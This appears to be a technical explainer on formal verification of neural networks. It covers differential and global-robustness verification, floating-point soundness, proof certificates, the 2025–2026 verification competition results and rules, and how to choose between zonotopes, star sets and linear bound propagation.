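False counterexamples also help the verifier decide where to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to find where the over-approximation is loosest, and compares three ways to obtain them. Linear programming is precise, but its solvers usually run on a CPU. A search for a real attack may fail, which leaves the verifier with neither a counterexample nor a proof. The third method, which the paper uses, takes the point where a linear lower bound on the safety margin, w·x + b, is lowest. Some verifiers already compute this bound, and over a box of inputs a formula gives its lowest point.

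In the small network, a simple version of this idea proves the property with three sets, whereas exact enumeration takes four. The maximum of 3 also occurs at α = (1, 1, 2, 1). There the first unit has its correct value, 2, but the second has 1 instead of 0, so the verifier splits the set at z₂ = 0. On the part with z₂ ≤ 0, the maximum falls to 2, which completes the proof for that part. On the other part, the maximum is still 3, at the input (1, −1), where the first unit has 1 instead of 0. Splitting that part at z₁ = 0 lowers the maximum to 2 on both pieces, which completes the proof.

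### Comparing two networks

The same checks can show that a compressed network behaves like the original. A coefficient vector identifies the same input in both networks, so the verifier can subtract one network's output from the other's.

Teuber and colleagues worked out in 2021 how to do this when both networks split the set. The verifier passes the input set through the first network. For each resulting set, it returns to the original input centre and generators but keeps the new predicate, and passes this smaller input set through the second network. The final predicate P includes the cuts from both networks, so both are affine on it. If their outputs are c₁ + G₁α and c₂ + G₂α, the largest difference in output i is the maximum over P of

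|(c₁ − c₂)ᵢ + (G₁ − G₂)ᵢα|.

The verifier tries the zonotope formula first and solves linear programs only if the result is too loose. (The first line of the paper's own derivation prints the second network's generators twice, but the next line is correct.)

For classifiers, it may be enough for both networks to choose the same label. For each label j, the verifier adds inequalities that make j score highest in the first network, then checks that no other label scores higher than j in the second. With five labels, this takes up to 20 linear programs for each final set.

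The experiments covered nine pairs of networks, four based on ACAS Xu and five on small digit classifiers. Exact splitting took 54,390 seconds in total, even with zonotope prefiltering. Over-approximating first and splitting only where necessary reduced this to 2,489 seconds, and further changes brought it to 1,553. The last of these changes was to try over-approximating after one fewer split than the previous path had needed. A rule based on the largest number of splits needed so far took 19,191 seconds, while knowing the required number in advance would have reduced the total to 635.

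The main competing method, MILPEquiv, encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program. The star-set method was faster on all four ACAS Xu pairs, and MILPEquiv exceeded the three-hour limit on three of them. MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit-classifier pairs.

The star-set method had a clearer advantage in finding counterexamples. It found a counterexample in 890 of 900 regions within two minutes each, while two versions of MILPEquiv did so in 305 and 315. However, each region was centred on an input where the two networks were already known to disagree, so running both networks on that input would have produced a counterexample. The test therefore compares the methods' search speed, but not their value over simple sampling.

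### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Subtracting the outputs works less well when the verifier over-approximates ReLU units. Each network then gets its own error coefficients, and these cannot cancel.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, address this with a differential zonotope, which bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. Their verifier, VeryDiff, updates it alongside a zonotope for each network. If x and x′ are the inputs to an affine layer in the two networks, the difference between the layer's outputs is

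(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂x′ + b₂) = W₁(x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the others add the effect of the changed weights and biases. At a ReLU unit, the difference between the two outputs lies between zero and the difference between the two inputs. Two units with equal inputs therefore have equal outputs, even if both are unstable.

Suppose compression changes the small network's output to h₁ + 0.9h₂ and leaves the first layer unchanged. The true difference is 0.1h₂, which ranges from 0 to 0.2. If the verifier passes a zonotope through each network separately and subtracts the results, the four error coefficients remain in the difference, which then ranges from −2 to 2.1. With a differential zonotope, the difference is zero in the hidden layer. The output layer then adds 0.1h₂, and the zonotope bounds h₂ between −1 and 2, so the difference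 is between −0.1 and 0.2.

VeryDiff had median speedups of more than 10x in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5x in the ninth, when checking that two networks' outputs differ by less than a given amount. It gave no benefit when checking that both networks choose the same label. If the top two scores are nearly tied, even a small difference between the networks' outputs can change the label.

### Two inputs to one network

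Athavale and colleagues use differential zonotopes to prove global robustness, which concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a large region rather than changes to one given input. Any useful classifier gives different labels to some nearby inputs, because they lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The method therefore considers only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

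Here the two runs use the same network but different inputs, so their coefficients cannot all be shared. For an input between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.1, the verifier writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05β and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05β′.

Each input covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05β − 0.05β′, covers exactly −0.1 to 0.1. Simpler encodings fail. If x and x′ shared every coefficient, they would always be equal, and the verifier would miss every real change. If x′ were x plus an extra term, 0.1β′, it could range from −0.1 to 1.1, which extends outside the region.

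The verifier splits the input set by halving the interval of a coefficient. Halving the interval of α, for example, gives one part in which both inputs range from 0 to 0.55 and another in which they range from 0.45 to 1. The overlap ensures that every allowed pair appears in at least one part. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.53, which lie on either side of the cut.

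Confidence is computed with softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into probabilities. A confidence above τ implies that the top score exceeds every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 when τ is 0.9. The verifier uses this weaker, linear condition in its final check. For every ordered pair of different labels, it solves a linear program to see whether the first input could confidently receive the first label and the second input the second label. If none of these programs has a solution, the network is robust. Otherwise, the verifier runs the network on the pair of inputs it found and splits if they are not a real counterexample.

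The resulting tool, TwoSafe, verified a 500-unit network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. With changes of up to 0.01 and confidence above 0.9 for both inputs, the proof took 11 seconds and needed no splits. On part of the input space of an ACAS Xu network, with changes of up to 0.001, the proof took 146 seconds and 2,838 splits at a confidence of 0.99. At a confidence of 0.6, it took 6,914 seconds and 168,798 splits. The earlier method, which its developers tested on at most 15 ReLU units, ran out of time or memory on these networks or returned false counterexamples.

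Such a proof is vacuous if no input in the region reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs for every network except the ACAS Xu one, so the result for that network may be vacuous.

### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat all numbers as exact, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, although subtracting first would give 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a program adds terms.

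Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1) in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They note that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

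One could instead verify the program code that runs the network, including its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general software verifiers on 912 examples. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding affects both the network's run and the verifier's calculations. Murray studied a verifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. The verifier calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that contradicted the verifier's guarantees, but only for input changes of about 0.000002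 or less. A search around the test images at the usual, much larger change sizes found no counterexamples. Murray also altered the weights of a digit classifier to magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of the 9,549 test images with guarantees had a nearby image that the network classified differently.

A separate bound on the network's rounding error removes this problem. If rounding changes the output by at most δ, proving that y < 2.5 − δ in exact arithmetic shows that the computed output stays below 2.5. The small network's true maximum is 2, so δ can be any value below 0.5.

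The verifier's own rounding is easy to handle for a zonotope because the range formula consists of sums and products, so the program can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. This loosens the bounds, sometimes severely. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. The standard version could prove almost nothing on four of them.

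Linear programs are harder to protect against rounding error. Bak and colleagues did not account for it in their 2020 verifier, mostly because they lacked a fast solver that rounded outward. Solvers also use tolerances, so they accept points that violate a constraint very slightly. If a solver treats an empty set as non-empty for this reason, the verifier only does extra work. The opposite mistake is dangerous because the verifier may drop a set that contains a real counterexample.

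Comparing two similar networks makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a unit's input is α₁ + α₂ in one network and α₁ + 1.0001α₂ in the other. The values of α₁ and α₂ for which the first input is positive and the second is negative form a sliver at most 0.0001 wide. Teuber and colleagues found in 2021 that linear program solvers often give unreliable results on such sets. In one case, the solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on which problems it had been given earlier, or reported that the problem had no solution. The team switched to 64-bit numbers and required an exact solver, which calculates with fractions, to confirm that a set was empty before the verifier dropped it.

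### Checking the solver's answer

A verifier can also use a fast, inexact solver and check its answer exactly. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the solver returns its dual multipliers as fractions, and a separate program combines the inequalities in exact arithmetic to confirm that they prove the bound or the contradiction.

The multipliers themselves need not be perfect. In the cell where both units of the small network are on, adding −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 proves that y = 2α₁ is at least 0. Suppose the solver returns the multipliers 0.999 and 1.001 instead of 1 and 1. The sum becomes

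−2α₁ − 0.002α₂ ≤ 0.

Since −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, this proves y ≥ −0.002. The error in the multipliers loosens the bound slightly but does not invalidate it.

If a proof uses splitting, the checker needs a record of every cut and a set of multipliers for each final part. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such proofs as trees whose leaves each contain a contradiction. A counterexample is much easier to check, because one can run the network on it.

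### The 2026 counterexample rules

Even running the network may not settle whether a counterexample is valid when an output is very close to the limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. The tolerance changed the problem, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

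Suppose outputs of 2.00005 or more were unsafe in the small network. The network is safe, because its true maximum output is 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on inputs, the input (1.00005, 0) would count as a counterexample, because its output is 2.0001. With the same tolerance on outputs, the input (1, 0) would also count as one.

In 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs, so they would reject (1.00005, 0). They ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of standard software and ignored the output that the tool reported. If the result met the definition of unsafe exactly, the counterexample was correct. If it fell short by no more than 0.0001, as with (1, 0), the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had proved the property. An incorrect answer carries a 150-point penalty, while a correct one earns 10 points.

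The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the limit could still be classified differently under different software or hardware.

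## Choosing a representation for a given network

The choice among a zonotope, a single star set and exact splitting depends mostly on how many ReLU units are unstable, because each unstable unit either enlarges the stored set or increases the number of sets.

### How fast the sets grow

| Method | Added by each unstable unit | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | one generator | stays at one |
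| Single star set | one coefficient and three inequalities | stays at one |
| Exact splitting | one inequality in each part | can double |

Suppose a verifier has passed 1,000 unstable units and now reaches a layer of 250 units. The next table gives the estimated size of a set at that point, for a network with five inputs and for a digit classifier with 784. The estimates assume eight bytes per number and include zeros, so a program that stores only the non-zero entries would need less memory.

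| Method | Inputs | Coefficients | Inequalities | Memory per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 | 1,005 | none | 2 MB |
| Single star set | 5 | 1,005 | 3,010 | 26 MB |
| Exact splitting, one part | 5 | 5 | up to 1,010 | up to 0.06 MB |
| Zonotope | 784 | 1,784 | none | 3.6 MB |
| Single star set | 784 | 1,784 | 4,568 | 69 MB |
| Exact splitting, one part | 784 | 784 | up to 2,568 | up to 18 MB |

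An ordinary computer has enough memory for any one of these sets, but solving the linear programs is a bigger problem. To find the ranges of all 250 units in the digit classifier, the verifier solves up to 500 linear programs, each with 1,784 variables and 4,568 constraints. Each step of the textbook simplex method updates a table of about 8 million entries, while finding a unit's range with the zonotope formula only requires adding 1,784 absolute values.

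Exact splitting keeps the linear programs smaller, but with 1,000 unstable units it can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parts, or about 10³⁰¹. A depth-first search keeps at most 1,000 sets waiting, and these take up to 60 MB of memory with five inputs and up to 18 GB with 784.

### Merging generators in a zonotope

A verifier can replace two parallel generators with their sum without changing the zonotope. For example, α₁(1, 1) + α₂(2, 2) covers the same points as β(3, 3). *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) extends this to formats with constraints on the coefficients. It appends each coefficient's constraint entries to its generator and merges two coefficients only if the resulting vectors are parallel.

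Few generators in a trained network are exactly parallel, so a larger reduction adds points to the set. A simple method replaces a group of generators with the smallest box around them, which takes one generator per coordinate. In the small network, the zonotope of hidden outputs has the generators (½, ½), (½, −½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). Replacing the first two with their box gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each of these is parallel to one of the other two generators, and merging the parallel pairs leaves (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5).

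Each hidden output still ranges from −1 to 2 because boxing preserves the sum of absolute values in each row. The next layer loses precision because the two entries of (½, −½) no longer cancel in the sum h₁ + h₂, so the output range widens from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4].

The verifier therefore has to choose which generators to merge. In the 250-unit layer above, it could keep the 500 longest and replace the other 1,284 with a box, leaving 750 generators. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the classic reduction methods were designed for sets with few generators and at most about 100 dimensions. These methods also optimize only how tightly the result fits the current set. *RAZeR* (2026) instead estimates how badly each reduction will affect later steps and picks a method for each generator. According to Albarghouthi, network verification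 tools occasionally use a rule of thumb to remove some generators.

Merging also weakens the link to the inputs that the refinement method of Koller and colleagues relies on. Once the verifier merges an input's coefficient with others, it can no longer trace that input separately.

### Removing coefficients from a star set

A star set can be rewritten with fewer coefficients without adding any points to it. *A Novel Reduction Method for Star Sets* (Vkhkryan, 2024) uses the fact that a matrix with more columns than rows has linearly dependent columns. A change of coefficients makes the surplus generators zero. The coefficients of these zero generators still restrict the others through the predicate, so the last step eliminates them from the inequalities, for example by Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

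In the small network, the relaxed star set gives y = α₃ + α₄, with four coefficients for a one-dimensional output. Eliminating three of them and dropping redundant inequalities gives the same set with one coefficient, equal to y, where 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

In larger networks, eliminating coefficients from a star set can greatly increase the number of inequalities. Vkhkryan tested this method on ACAS Xu, using a newer elimination algorithm that returns fewer inequalities than Fourier–Motzkin. On property 3 for network 1-1, 21 unstable units produced a star set with 26 coefficients and 73 inequalities. Removing three coefficients took 283 seconds and left 88,891 inequalities. The program failed to finish within an hour in 10 of 22 cases, and in the other 12 it could not analyse the next layer. Without any reduction, analysing a whole network took about ten seconds on average.

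A verifier can remove coefficients with less computation if it allows extra points in the set, as Teuber and colleagues do with the coefficients that parallelograms add. This is the more realistic option for most networks.

### Images, graphs and uncertain weights

The centre and generators do not have to be vectors. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a version of the verifier NNV that uses one star-set template for several kinds of data. In each case, the generators have the same type as the centre.

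| Variant | What the centre and generators contain |
|---|---|
| Star set | vectors |
| ImageStar | images with height, width and colour channels |
| VolumeStar | videos or three-dimensional scans |
| GraphStar | features of a graph's nodes and edges, stored with its connections |
| ModelStar | a layer's values, with generators that come from uncertain weights |

A convolution is an affine map, so these sets pass through it exactly. VeriVITAL recommends ImageStar for convolutional networks because it preserves the spatial arrangement of the pixels. To support a new kind of data, a programmer only has to write code for its particular layers. But the sets grow with the data, so more frames or larger images would need more memory and time. VolumeStar verified 7 of 10 four-frame digit videos at each of three perturbation sizes, taking about 36 seconds per video.

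ModelStar answers a different question, namely whether a network still works if its weights change slightly, as they do under quantization. For a single fixed input, the values entering a layer are known numbers, so the layer's output is linear in its weights. Each uncertain weight can then have its own coefficient. At the input (1, 0), both hidden outputs of the small network are 1. If each output weight can change by up to 0.1, then

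y = 2 + 0.1β₁ + 0.1β₂,

which ranges from 1.8 to 2.2. This is exact. If the weights of several layers vary, the output contains products of coefficients, which a star set cannot represent, so the verifier has to over-approximate.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. They let the weights of one layer change by up to 0.2% of their range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images, while another method, Certificated-Robust, verified 13. Images that were not verified may still be safe. Perturbing a wide layer or several layers adds many coefficients, which makes the linear programs at later ReLU layers much slower to solve. ModelStar also covers only the change in the weights, not the integer arithmetic of a quantized network.

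### Linear bound propagation

The most successful tool in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation rather than zonotopes or star sets. This method starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backwards through the layers, replacing ReLU outputs with linear functions of their inputs until only the network's inputs remain.

An unstable unit needs two lines. The upper one is the top edge of the triangle, h ≤ λ(z − l). The lower one is h ≥ az, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. For an upper bound, the verifier uses the upper line wherever h has a positive weight and the lower line wherever its weight is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. In the small network, with the same slope a for both units, this gives

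y ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

y ≥ az₁ + az₂ = 2ax₁ ≥ −2a.

Depending on the slope a, the method can give the same range as the zonotope or the single star set. With a = ½, which is λ here, the two lines are parallel and form the zonotope's parallelogram, so the range is the same as the zonotope's, [−1, 3]. The ranges also match in deeper networks if the method and the zonotope both use slope λ throughout and the same unit ranges. With a = 0, the range is [0, 3], as for the single star set. The inequality h ≥ az is a weighted average of the triangle's inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so choosing a slope means choosing dual multipliers for the star set's linear program. If the method and the linear program both start from the tightest unit ranges that the triangles allow, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program.

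α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. After a split, it also searches for multipliers for the new inequalities, like those in the one-line proof that y ≥ 0 where both hidden units are on. These multipliers are what the "β" in the tool's name refers to.

Working backwards helps most when a network has many inputs and few outputs. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image can vary, a zonotope starts with 150,528 generators of 150,528 numbers each, which take about 181 GB if the zeros are stored. A backward pass instead carries one row of numbers for each bound, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine rows at the output. The method must also bound hidden units, each of which needs another row, so deeper networks require more and longer passes. These passes are matrix operations, which suit a GPU.

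Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV with a MathWorks library that uses DeepPoly, an earlier method of this kind. On a small residual network for recognizing digits, both tools verified all 25 images at each of four perturbation sizes. As the perturbation grew from 1/255 to 8/255, NNV's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds, while the library always took about 10 seconds.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

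α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, and again in 2025 and 2026. In the competition's main track, the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that. The ranking adds up the points from all 24 benchmarks. The following table takes six of the 13 tools from the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues.

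| Place | Tool | Main sets or bounds | Total score | Benchmarks with points | ACAS Xu instances decided (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2,344.0 | 24 | 186 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets | 2,278.6 | 24 | 186 |
| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | 1,813.6 | 24 | 186 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets with a zonotope prefilter | 1,149.5 | 19 | 177 |
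| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 13 | 184 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets and zonotopes | 489.3 | 11 | 183, and one penalty |

The university group that developed nnenum built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck's second place shows that the two formats can still contribute to a leading tool, although it also uses linear bounds and a GPU.

NNV scored no points on five benchmarks: traffic signs, the large image network VGG-16, vision transformers, an object detector, and SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples for detecting faulty verifiers. CORA scored on 13 benchmarks: ACAS Xu, SoundnessBench, three from control, and eight with networks for digits, distorted digits, indoor scenes, image generation, engine life, malware, text and encoded logic formulas. It scored no points on the larger image classifiers. nnenum scored on ten of CORA's 13 benchmarks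 and on one from computer systems.

These totals are weak evidence about zonotopes and star sets themselves. On the 13 benchmarks where CORA scored, it had 1,055.5 points to NNV's 922.9. NNV finished ahead overall because it also scored on seven benchmarks where CORA had no points.

The search for counterexamples also affects the totals. On a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 units, the best tools proved 25 properties and found 127 counterexamples. nnenum proved 21 properties, as many as CORA, but found only one counterexample, while NNV found 104 counterexamples but proved no properties. Both nnenum and NNV use star sets, so the representation cannot explain the difference between their results.

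nnenum also lost points to penalties. It answered 78% of the text benchmark correctly, but 54 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples cut its score there to 2.9. Without any penalties, it would have scored about 617 points in total and still placed 11th. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, while the other five tools had a GPU. NNV used its GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees, so some of its results may not be proofs.

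*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks only seven tools, in the order α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under another scoring scheme that the organisers considered. All seven tools returned in 2026, and nnenum was again sixth among them, so its drop to 11th overall was entirely due to new entrants.

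### A procedure for choosing

The figures below are rough guides, because no fixed number of inputs or unstable units determines which method to use. It is reasonable to start with the method that needs the least computation and try another only if it fails.

1. **Search for a counterexample, then make one cheap pass over the whole region.** The pass can use a zonotope or linear bounds, and it also shows how many units look unstable. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, does nothing more than this. It decided 149 of 150 instances on the malware benchmark and 92 of 186 on ACAS Xu.

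2. **If that fails and the star set's linear programs are affordable, try a single star set.** This is most promising with up to a few hundred unstable units. It can also be worth trying before exact splitting on a small network. On 20 instances of ACAS Xu property 3, Tumlin and colleagues proved ten with a single star set, in an average of 0.7 seconds per instance. Exact splitting proved eight and exceeded a 15-minute limit on nine others. A version that solved fewer linear programs took 0.3 seconds but proved only one.

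3. **With about ten inputs or fewer, split.** Exact star sets with a zonotope prefilter suit small networks and do not need a GPU. On a benchmark of controllers with four inputs, nnenum and NNV both decided all 60 instances. For larger networks, it may be better to divide the input box and pass a zonotope through each part on a GPU. Another benchmark has only two inputs, but its networks have up to 67 million parameters. CORA, which splits both inputs and units, proved 19 of its 20 true properties, while nnenum proved three.

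4. **With hundreds of inputs and a thousand or more unstable units, use linear bounds or zonotopes on a GPU, and split only where necessary.** Without a GPU, a zonotope or a star set with few linear programs is the practical choice. In a deep network, tighter ranges and splits in the early layers are often worth the extra time, because errors there widen every later range.

The choice also depends on the kind of answer the user needs. A user who needs a definite yes or no has to allow splitting, whichever set the verifier uses. A user who needs the exact reachable set, or every violating input, needs exact star sets. CORA's refinement is unsuitable here because it discards inputs it has proved safe, so its final set may not contain all the outputs.

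If every sound method runs out of time, sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues checked three properties of an object detector this way, in about two minutes each. With 99.9% confidence, the set they computed contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. The remaining inputs could include a counterexample, and an attacker would not choose inputs at random.
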